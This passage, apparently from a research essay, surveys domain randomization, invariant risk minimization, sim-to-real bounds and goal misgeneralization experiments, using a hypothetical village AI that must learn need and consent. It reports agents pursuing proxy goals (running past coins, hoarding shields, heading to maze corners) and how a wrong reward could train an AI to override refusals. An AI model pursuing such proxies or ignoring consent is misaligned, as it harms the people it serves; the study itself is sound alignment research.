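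$$\mathcal{L}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x,e}\Big[\ell\big(f(o(x,e)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This is the penalty averaged over situations and over ways of presenting them.

Suppose that the correct answer depends only on $x$, and that the simulator draws $e$ independently of $x$. For any rule, we can compute the average penalty separately for each value of $e$, such as villages with squeaky voices and villages with deep voices. Suppose the average is lowest in the squeaky villages. A second rule could ignore voices and treat every villager as the first rule would treat a squeaky-voiced villager in the same situation. Its average penalty in every kind of village would equal the first rule's average in squeaky villages, so its overall average can't be higher than the first rule's.

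Rabinovitz and colleagues prove a version of this for networks that process relevant and nuisance features separately, an assumption they admit is idealistic. They show that some rule that ignores voices is at least as good as any other, but not that training will find such a rule.

The argument breaks down if the correct answer depends on $e$. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a red target. If the designer randomizes the target's colour, the images no longer match the reward. The paper shows that a variation is safe if it leaves the rewards and the course of events unchanged, even if it is unrealistic. For the village AI, the words "no, thank you" matter in the same way as the target's colour. If the designer randomizes them as one more detail of local speech and keeps rewarding the AI for feeding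 whoever is hungry, the AI will learn that refusals make no difference.

It also fails if $e$ varies with $x$. Suppose hungry villagers usually have squeaky voices. An AI that can read hunger perfectly doesn't need the voices, but if hunger is hard to read and pitch is easy, using pitch will improve its score.

Randomization can even teach a network to encode a nuisance feature. Rabinovitz and colleagues studied networks that learn without labels by picking out which of many images comes later in the same video. When each video has its own random texture, the network can find the right image by matching textures, so encoding the texture helps it do the task. They fixed this by rendering the later image again with a different texture, which made the learned features much more robust. An AI that learned its concepts partly by predicting what it would see next could have the same problem in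 the village, because a villager who squeaks now will probably squeak a moment later.

### Tears and health bars

Suppose an agent meets two simulated people and must choose which one to help. Exactly one needs help, and exactly one is crying. In 95% of worlds the person crying is the one who needs help, so the rule "help the one who cries" scores 95%. If the designer instead chooses at random who cries, the rule scores 50%, no better than guessing.

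The agent could also judge from each person's history, such as who has gone longer without food. Suppose this is right 80% of the time and its mistakes have nothing to do with tears. Finally, suppose the simulator displays a health bar above each person's head, as many video games do, and the bar is always accurate.

| Rule | Tears mark need in 95% of worlds | Tears assigned at random | Random tears and an accurate health bar |
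|---|---|---|---|
| Help the one who cries | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge from each person's history | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the health bar | (no bar) | (no bar) | 100% |

Randomizing tears does what the designer wanted in the middle column, where the best rule uses people's histories. In the last column, the best rule is to follow the health bar, and varying tears further will never lower its score. The agent scores 100% in training with this rule, but it may have learned nothing else about need when it enters the real world, where nobody has a health bar.

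The designer could remove the bar or make it wrong in some worlds. A few errors wouldn't be enough, though, because a bar that is right 90% of the time is still more accurate than a rule that is right 80% of the time. The designer has to make the misleading clue less reliable than the evidence the agent is supposed to use, or make that evidence easier to read.

A simulator could easily contain the equivalent of a health bar by accident. For example, the program might make every hungry villager walk at exactly half speed, or a language model playing the villagers might use the same few phrases whenever its instructions mention distress. Byrnes's and Cannell's proposals would both be vulnerable to this, since an innate drive could attach to the stock phrases as easily as to the need behind them.

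Randomizing tears also teaches the agent to ignore real evidence. If tears mark need 95% of the time in the real world too, an agent that ignores them scores 80% there instead of 95%. That loss is worthwhile if the agent will meet people who cry to deceive it. If tears point to the wrong person 95% of the time, an agent that follows them scores 5%, while one that ignores them still scores 80%.

An agent can keep some of both advantages by learning which kind of world it is in. Suppose tears are 95% reliable in half the worlds and random in the other half. An agent that cannot tell these worlds apart does best to ignore tears and score 80%. If it stays in one world long enough, and finds out afterwards who needed help, it can learn whether tears are reliable there. It then approaches 95% in half the worlds and 80% in the rest, an average of 87.5%. OpenAI's robot hand showed the same ability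 to adapt when it worked out the size of the block.

### Showing the same situation twice

A simulator can also present one situation in two ways and train the network to respond to both alike. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analyse this method. They call the part of a situation that stays the same in both versions its *content*, and the part that may change its *style*. The network $g$ turns each version into a list of numbers, and training minimizes

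$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(o)-g(\tilde{o})\big\|^{2}-H\big(g(o)\big),$$

where $o$ and $\tilde{o}$ are the two versions. The first term penalizes the network for responding to them differently. The entropy $H$ rewards it for spreading its outputs out, since otherwise it could satisfy the first term by giving the same output for everything.

They prove that the best such network keeps all the information about content and none about style beyond what the content implies. Style may depend on content, so needy villagers can cry more often than others, provided that the simulator shows the same needy villager with and without tears. This is an advantage over the argument about squeaky voices, which needed $x$ and $e$ to be independent.

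The theorem assumes that each observation contains enough information to recover the content and style behind it, and that every style feature has some chance of changing between versions. It also assumes unlimited data, training that finds the best possible solution, and a network with as many outputs as there are content features. Finally, it treats every feature as continuous, although some, such as the kind of object in a picture, are not.

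Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this with images they made of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a cow and a dragon, under coloured lights. When the two versions were small crops of the same image, the network recorded the background's colour almost perfectly, but a simple classifier reading the network's output named the object correctly only 14% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The background played the same role as a health bar, because its colour was easy to detect and the same in both crops. When they distorted the colours as well as cropping, the classifier named the object correctly essentially every time.

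They also changed the underlying scene, such as by moving the object or the light, instead of editing the finished image. The network then always kept the object's identity, whichever features they changed. That is encouraging for simulation, where a designer can edit the scene. But when they changed only positions, the network also kept the background's colour, so a later learner could still have used that colour.

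Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that whoever chooses the variations also chooses what counts as content, and they advise particular care in fields like medicine. They also note that style, such as tears, can be useful evidence. Ignoring style is the best policy only if it might change in the most harmful way possible. Isolating need as content also doesn't make it a value concept.

### Finding the nuisance features automatically

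Unlike the approaches so far, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) aims to spare the designer from listing the nuisance features. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. Grass predicts cows in both countries, but not equally well, which suggests that a learner shouldn't rely on it. A cow's shape should be equally informative in both.

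*Invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, turns this into a training objective. The learner looks for a representation $\Phi$ of its observations and a classifier $w$ that uses it. If $R_i$ is the average loss in environment $i$, IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_i R_i(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimizes } R_i(\,\cdot\circ\Phi)\text{ for every } i.$$

The constraint requires the best way of using the representation to be the same in every environment. The learner needs each example labeled with its environment, but it doesn't need a list of nuisance features.

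Arjovsky and colleagues tested a practical approximation on handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but they changed a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that recognised every digit would score 75%. They then coloured the digits red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test.

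| Training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

A model trained in the ordinary way learned to follow colour and did much worse than chance when the colours were switched. IRM mostly avoided this with only two environments. A model trained on grey images did even better, so a designer who already knows that colour is a nuisance should remove or randomize it. IRM is meant for clues the designer hasn't noticed.

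IRM can reject a clue only if the clue's reliability differs between environments. The best way to use an accurate health bar is the same in every environment, so IRM unfortunately wouldn't reject it.

The number of environments is also a problem. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a simple model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and $d_e$ others have a relation that varies. They assume unlimited data from each environment, and at first that everything is linear. Apart from a few degenerate cases, IRM then finds the right predictor if the number of environments $E$ satisfies

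$$E>d_e,$$

and otherwise its best solution relies on features that vary.

Variations in different features can cancel out, so a combination of features can look stable even when each one varies. Suppose tears are linked to need with strength 3 in one world and 1 in another, while trembling is linked to need with strength 1 in the first world and 3 in the second. The strengths add up to 4 in both worlds, so "tears plus trembling" looks like a stable sign of need. A third world where both strengths are 1 shows that it isn't, because the sum there is only 2. Each additional varying feature gives the learner another way to form a combination that only looks stable, and it takes another world to rule that combination out.

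Simulated worlds are easy to generate, so a designer could perhaps make more worlds than there are varying features, though it's unclear whether anyone could count those features. The nonlinear case is more worrying. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves correctly on almost all the training data but relies on the varying features in environments sufficiently unlike those in training. If those features then predict the wrong answer, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. They don't show that training would produce this predictor, only that it scores nearly perfectly on the practical version of IRM's objective, almost the same as the right predictor. To rule it out, the training environments have to cover roughly the whole range of possible environments, and in that case ordinary training should work about as well.

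Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail even on simple problems much like the ones that motivated it, and can perform worse in new environments than ordinary training does. Mozifian and colleagues had more success combining randomization with a different objective that rewards invariance, which improved transfer to a real robot arm compared with randomization alone. They could also choose what to vary, whereas IRM depends on whatever differences its environments happen to have.

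A successful invariance method finds a set of features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions on how the environments vary, these sets are exactly the ones that include all the label's direct causes and none of its effects. There may be many such sets, and the smallest contains only the direct causes.

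A learner that kept only the causes of a label would have trouble with a concept like need. Going three days without food is a cause of need, while tears, groans and asking for help are effects of it. People mostly recognize need in strangers by its effects, but this learner would have to know what had happened to the man on the kerb and couldn't use the look on his face. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid calling effects of the label "spurious", because their correlation with the label is real even when its strength varies from place to place.

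The AI in the village should therefore treat tears as evidence whose strength depends on the circumstances. Training it to be completely invariant to tears would probably be a mistake, and is further from what a policy with memory learns.

### How much performance carries over

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove the best-known guarantee for zero-shot transfer. They start with $M$ simulators that share the same possible states, actions and rewards but differ in how events unfold. One of them behaves exactly like the real world, although nobody knows which. Training finds the policy with the highest average reward across all the simulators. The *sim-to-real gap* is

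$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\text{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{real}},$$

the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would earn in the real world and the reward that the trained policy $\pi$ earns there.

If an episode lasts $H$ steps and each step is worth at most one point, the gap can't be larger than $H$. Chen and colleagues show that for the trained policy it is at most of the order of

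$$D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}.$$

$D$ is the *diameter*, an upper limit on the average time needed to get from any state to any other. The bound on total loss grows roughly with the square root of the episode length $H$, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

The proof relies on policies having memory. A policy with memory can experiment to find out which simulator it is in and then act accordingly, losing some reward while it experiments and little afterwards. Suppose this policy loses at most $C$ points in any simulator. The trained policy has the best average reward, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Even if all its losses fell in one of the $M$ simulators, and that one happened to be the real world, it would lose at most $MC$ there.

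A policy without memory can't run these experiments, so it keeps making the same mistakes in any simulator that doesn't suit it. In the worst case, its total loss grows in proportion to episode length. This fits the robot experiments, where memory improved transfer.

The guarantee is weak when there are many simulators. With ten thousand villages, $M^3$ is a trillion, so ignoring the constants, the logarithm and the diameter, the bound is useful only for episodes of more than a trillion steps, or over 30,000 years at one action per second. For simulators that are clearly distinguishable, Chen and colleagues prove a better bound that barely grows with episode length. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightens this bound further, but it still grows with the cube of the number of simulators.

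For ranges with infinitely many possible settings, as in most robot experiments, the bound replaces the factor $M$ with one over the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world. It also requires the policy to perform similarly in similar simulators. Adding villages that look nothing like reality therefore makes the guarantee worse. But wider ranges improved the performance of OpenAI's robot hand, so I wouldn't use a worst-case bound to decide how much to randomize.

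Later work has extended parts of the theory. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) credits Fujinami and colleagues (2025) with showing that randomization makes the best possible use of data in the long run when the system is linear. That result does not cover people, who are not linear systems. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all the bounds on the gap known to its authors assume, at a minimum, a finite set of actions, whereas most robots can move their joints by any amount.

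A learner with a small average loss can also fail seriously in some cases. *SPiDR* (2025) deals with robots that must keep some harm, such as damage, below a limit. A policy that stays below the limit on average across randomized simulators may still exceed it in the real world. Across the simulated villages, an AI could average very few injuries but cause all of them in the few villages that resemble our world.

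In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) avoid averages because an average error of 25% could mean a rule that is perfect in three quarters of worlds and always wrong in the rest. They ask how many randomly drawn worlds a learner must see before its rule works tolerably in nearly all the others. Their method chooses the rule with the lowest worst-case error across the training worlds.

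The number of worlds needed is roughly proportional to a quantity called the *domain shattering dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of worlds in which, for every way of splitting the set into two groups, the learner has some rule available that does clearly well in one group and badly in the other. The worlds in such a set are different enough to need separate checking. The dimension is at most of the order of $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is a standard measure of how flexible the learner's rules are and $\alpha$ is the margin between the error the designer will tolerate and the error of the best rule. If the worlds are all similar enough, the dimension is 1.

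Dwork and colleagues' result is much more encouraging than Rosenfeld's because it only concerns new worlds drawn from the same distribution as the training worlds, while Rosenfeld's allows new worlds to differ in any way. The rule "follow the health bar" would easily pass Dwork's test, since it works in every new simulated world that has a health bar.

### What a social simulator could satisfy

Some of these assumptions are easy to satisfy in a simulated village. The designer can draw voices and body shapes independently of need, and can replay the same famine with different faces. The program also stores who is hungry, so the designer can remove a particular clue and check whether the AI still finds the hungry villager. This test would reveal that the AI relies on a health bar, but only if the designer thought to check for that. Mozifian and colleagues prove that one can identify the causes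 of reward by varying every relevant variable, at least when the relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian. A designer can do that for the variables they have listed, but they probably haven't listed the half-speed walk.

It is harder to ensure that the correct answer doesn't depend on the features the designer varies. This seems safe to assume for voices, but whether it holds for a feature that might bear on consent is as much an ethical question as an engineering one.

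Dwork and colleagues also need one rule that works tolerably in every world. "Help whoever is in need" might be such a rule, but "treat a nod as consent" is not if customs differ between worlds. The AI would instead have to learn the local custom, and each world would have to contain enough information for it to do so.

The theory also requires the real world to match one of the simulators, or come close. For a puck on a table, an engineer can measure friction and choose a range around it. Fickinger and colleagues show that the range can also be fitted automatically to real data. As the data grow, the fitted range narrows to the true settings, provided that the data distinguish them from the alternatives. If they don't, no method can identify the true settings from those data. Recordings of ordinary conversations might show how often people nod, but they can't show what a frightened person's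 nod means if nobody in them is afraid. The true settings must also be among the simulator's options, which is hard to ensure when the simulator imitates people.

Chen's assumption of finite diameter may be the least realistic one for a social world. It means that an agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. Chen and colleagues show that without it, the gap can be as large as the length of the episode allows. A robot arm can usually return to its starting position, but an AI can't bring back someone it has let die, and it may never regain the trust of someone whose refusal it ignored. The policy in Chen's proof learns about its world by trying things out, but the village AI can't safely learn everything it needs to know that way. When it was unsure, it would have to ask, watch, or wait, and the designer would have to build villages where doing so earned more reward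 than guessing.

Even if a simulator met all these conditions, the bounds would only limit how much reward the AI loses. They would not establish which goal it was pursuing when it earned the rest, although some theorems about regret, a related measure of lost reward, are relevant to that question.

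## Experiments on learned goals in randomized game worlds

One can test whether the village AI is pursuing need or round heads by putting it where the two goals call for different actions and watching what it does. Several groups have run similar tests on small agents in video games, using levels that vary at random much as the robots' simulators did.

Heading for round heads is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended one in training. A village with round-headed puppets is a *distinguishing situation*, because pursuing the proxy goal there earns less than pursuing the intended goal. *Goal misgeneralization* is competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations, even though the training reward was correct. It differs from a loss of skill, since an AI that lost its skills outside the simulation might trip over the man on the kerb, while one with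 the wrong goal would step round him to reach a balloon seller.

### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. One of their games was CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns ten points for reaching a coin. The agents trained on 100,000 program-generated levels, and in every one the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

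The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, and they learned to do so reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the number of agents that ran past the coin, and larger shares helped more. Training on 100,000 different layouts with the coin always at the right-hand end had done little to make agents pursue it. Agents learn to run and jump anywhere from varied layouts, but they have no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end when both goals earn full reward in every layout.

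In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a pool of nearly 100 million levels. Agents trained with the coin always at the end still ran past it when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough to prevent this, even when the coin was near the start in testing.

A little variation in training doesn't always make an agent generalize well. Langosco's team also trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the mouse still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account of goal misgeneralization shows that training could produce either goal but doesn't predict which.

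Identifying which proxy goal an agent has learned also takes some care. The CoinRun agents might have learned to run right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco's team tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agents ran straight through it all 114 times they reached it. The agents also had a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was there. The acting part had therefore learned to run right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. Byrnes's Thought Assessors work somewhat like a critic and could go wrong in the same way.

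### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah's team built another game on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains one point for each apple and loses one for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, the collision instead destroys the monster and uses up the shield. Shields earn no points, so the best strategy is to collect them while monsters remain and then focus on apples.

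The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but trained agents often destroy them all later. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and ate fewer apples as a result. Those trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

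The short-episode agents had plenty of practice, each training for at least 3 billion steps, or about 120 million episodes of 25 steps. They also had the information they needed, since apples earned points and shields never did. But always preferring shields lost them very few points while monsters were around, so training did little to discourage it. They learned a goal somewhere between the intended one and a pure preference for shields.

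If every training episode ended during a famine, the village AI might similarly keep hoarding grain after the harvest. To avoid this, the designer would have to let episodes run past the end of the famine. Changing the monsters' colours or the villagers' faces would not help.

### How rare is too rare

A simulator with enough variety might include a few distinguishing situations by luck. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many are enough. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average in level $\theta$, with later rewards discounted. $R$ is the intended goal and $\tilde R$ is the proxy goal, each expressed as a reward. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for $\tilde R$ is also best for $R$. It is distinguishing by a margin $C$ if some policy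 that is best for $\tilde R$ satisfies

$$\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)>C .$$

An agent can pursue the proxy perfectly in this level and still fall more than $C$ short of what the designer wanted. The margin $C$ specifies how badly an agent has to do to meet the definition. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco's earlier definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward without formally defining "low".

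Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, and scale the rewards so that every total lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most one point in each of the others. On average over the training levels, therefore,

$$V^{R}(\pi;\text{train})\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\text{train})-\alpha .$$

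Real training never finds exactly the best policy, so the paper's first theorem assumes that training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may stop at the policy that pursues the proxy. If a fraction $\beta$ of the situations in real use are distinguishing, that policy can lose more than $\beta C$ on average. For example, with $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.45 in real use.

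The theorem shows that such a policy exists and would pass, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether it does, using three games in which a mouse explores mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. They trained the mouse by domain randomization, drawing new levels from a fixed mixture throughout training. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with comparison runs at 0% and 100%.

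| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the mouse still did well in ordinary levels. When the cheese was away from the corner or off the dish, the mouse navigated competently to the corner or the dish.

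These percentages can't be applied directly to simulated villages. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers made the dish conspicuous by including its position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's position only once. When they included each once, domain randomization was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. So the more prominent the proxy, the more counterexamples the learner needed. Large round heads and squeaky voices are very prominent proxies.

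In the same game, training for up to 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million helped a little. Domain randomization then worked when one level in a thousand was distinguishing, but at lower shares it still did worse than the methods described below. This fits the theorem, since more training brings the policy closer to the best one and so lowers $\varepsilon$.

Suppose villagers refuse food in 20 of the 10,000 villages. An AI that ignores refusals fails in at most 0.2% of them, so training could easily leave this flaw uncorrected. A designer who has thought of refusals can make them common, but it is harder to guard against a proxy that nobody has thought of.

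### Searching for the levels where an agent falls short

*Regret* is the shortfall from the best achievable return:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

If the best possible mouse would score 0.9 in some maze and the current mouse scores 0.2, the current mouse's regret there is 0.7. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains why choosing training levels with high regret works well. Regret is low in easy levels, where the agent already does about as well as possible, and in impossible levels, where no agent can score. It is highest in levels that are solvable but that the agent handles badly.

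In *unsupervised environment design*, a program called the adversary chooses levels in which the agent has high regret, meaning that it scores far below the best possible score, and the agent trains on those levels. For example, a mouse that always goes to the corner of a maze has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when the cheese is somewhere else. The adversary will therefore choose mazes with the cheese away from the corner, even though no one programmed it to do so. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case in which the program choosing the levels draws them at random, without favoring any.

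The objective is *minimax expected regret*. Training looks for the policy whose regret in its own worst level is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ G^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Abdel Sadek's second theorem concerns any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum. For every possible mixture $\Lambda$ of the levels the adversary can choose from, such a policy satisfies

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon .$$

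The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels. This bound holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original simulator, and whatever the proxy goal was. Conversely, a policy whose average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ for every mixture is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

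In a social world, it is a strong assumption that the agent can see which level it is in. Suppose two villagers nod in the same way, one because she agrees and the other because she is afraid, and the AI can't learn anything more about either. Taking the ladder is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and leaving it is worth the reverse. The lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve is then 0.5, so the objective gives the AI no reason to reduce its regret in other villages below that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases and point to a refinement by Beukman and colleagues (2024) that can address the problem.

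In practice, the adversary works with a store of about 4,000 levels. One version draws new levels from the simulator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret. The agent trains only on levels from this store. As it improves on a level, its regret there falls and another level replaces it. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited levels that produce high regret, so one useful level can become hundreds of similar ones.

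In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method trained the mouse to reach the cheese when 1% of the simulator's levels were distinguishing, and some needed even fewer. Domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL did best when it could calculate regret exactly, and was then robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Even so, some policies had blind spots, particular squares where the mouse failed to collect the cheese. The regret-based runs also took about twice as long, because estimating regret required playing extra levels.

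A simpler adversary, which just picks the levels where the agent scores worst, failed badly in the two games where the researchers tried it. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes this adversary stored for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. The mouse could learn nothing from these mazes and ended up performing poorly even in ordinary ones. An adversary looking for villages where the AI does worst might similarly choose ones where it is already too late to save anyone.

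### Why it failed in Keys and Chests

Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return. In the mazes with cheese, this depends only on the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the researchers wrote a program that compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. Nobody can write such a program for most interesting tasks, so they also tested a rougher estimate of regret, the agent's highest score ever in that level minus its recent average.

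With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than plain domain randomization. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was worthwhile because each one could open a chest. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that went after every key wasted time. With so few chests, the mouse was unlikely to get a high score by chance. If the mouse has never done well in a level, its best score is close to its average, so the estimated regret is low. The adversary therefore can't distinguish a level that the mouse plays badly from one that nobody could play well. In the other games, a mouse on its way to the corner can bump into the cheese, and one such success is enough to show that a better score was possible.

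An AI that has never waited for an answer has no record of how much better things might have gone by waiting. The rough estimate of regret would therefore be low in the villages where the AI most needed training.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) confirms that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. The paper proposes a new estimate and a new way of generating levels. Together, these consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in large environments. The combination would be worth trying on Keys and Chests.

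Another approach is to choose levels by *learnability*, which is high when the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested this approach against goal misgeneralization. It might miss the most serious cases, because an agent that always pursues the wrong goal never succeeds in a distinguishing level, so the level's learnability is zero.

### What the search takes for granted

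The theorem about minimax regret covers only levels that the adversary can reach. The regret-based methods also failed when the simulator never produced a distinguishing level and edits could not create one. ACCEL succeeded without any distinguishing levels at the start when edits could put the cheese anywhere, but someone still had to make the cheese movable. If every simulated village displays accurate health bars and no edit can remove them, an AI that follows the bars has no regret in any village, so the adversary cannot find a level that exposes the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly proves that if two goals favour exactly the same behaviour throughout training, a method that guarantees only that an agent is capable and does well in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

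Abdel Sadek and colleagues also explicitly assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels the search finds. They acknowledge that in practice reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. A correct reward was easy to specify in their games because it is clear whether a mouse has reached the cheese.

With a wrong reward, the method would teach the AI bad behavior. Suppose the village program counts every fed villager as a success, including those who refused food. An AI that respects refusals then scores below the maximum, so it has high regret in villages where people refuse. The adversary will keep selecting those villages for training until the AI learns to feed people against their will. Under domain randomization, the same mistake in 0.2% of villages might have had little effect. Searching for regret trains an AI to pursue whatever the reward measures, so the method is only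 as good as the designer's judgment in unusual cases. For moral questions, it's unclear who could supply a correct reward.

### Goals learned early

Even when many levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, an agent may pursue the proxy for a while before it learns the goal. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents in a small grid with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first, the agents moved up and left. Next they headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. In the third stage, they went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply between stages, while a mathematical measure of the policy's complexity rose. This matched the researchers' theory for an idealized learner, in which simple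 policies with high regret give way to complex ones with low regret. If training stops too soon, the agent is left with a simple proxy, even though its levels were sufficient for learning the intended goal.

The order of training can matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a second object. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, most of which were new to them. The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a simple score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

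The agents still valued features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value it more and valued the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Similarly, an AI raised first among hungry villagers with round heads might learn less about hunger from later villages if the heads there were still round. This suggests starting with varied villages instead of adding variety at the end. The evidence is limited, though, because the second stage of training didn't penalize the agents for pursuing the first object, as an adversary that searched for high-regret worlds would have.

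Shape influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Langosco's team had found the opposite in a similar test, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both teams used convolutional networks, a standard type for images. It is evidently hard to predict which surface feature an agent will learn to pursue, even in a maze with two objects.

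### Mice and coins

All of these agents were small networks that learned from scratch in simple games. Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one run for each course of training. The intended goals were also simple: a coin is one object in one place, and the network receives it directly as pixels or as a mark on a grid. Need and consent have no fixed appearance, so an agent would have to learn to recognize them before it could pursue goals that depend on them. None of these experiments tested whether an agent can learn an abstract concept and a goal that depends on it at the same time.

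The researchers built most of the games to produce goal misgeneralization, so the results don't show how common it is. Shah's team says this about its own examples and calls for systematic estimates. The team also reports one case that nobody had designed, in an agent that another group had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a partner that knew the order. When Shah's team paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, although it lost points at every wrong sphere and could see the losses.

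In these studies, "goal" also mostly describes behaviour. The mouse acts as if it were trying to reach the corner, which is enough to predict where it will go in the next maze. This behaviour doesn't establish that the network represents the corner as something to be reached, or that a more capable system trained in the same way would form the same kind of goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are hopeful about more capable AI systems because such systems should also be better adversaries, able to find or invent rare situations that today's methods miss. That could solve the problem in Keys and Chests, where the search failed because no player was good enough to show what was possible.

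## Experiments on cooperation with varied partners and worlds

The mice and the coin-collectors were alone in most of their games, so those experiments could not show whether an agent cares about others. Other researchers have randomized social conditions, such as an agent's partners, their conventions, and how much they share each other's rewards. This is closer to Cannell's varied societies, and it has often made agents much better at working with unfamiliar partners.

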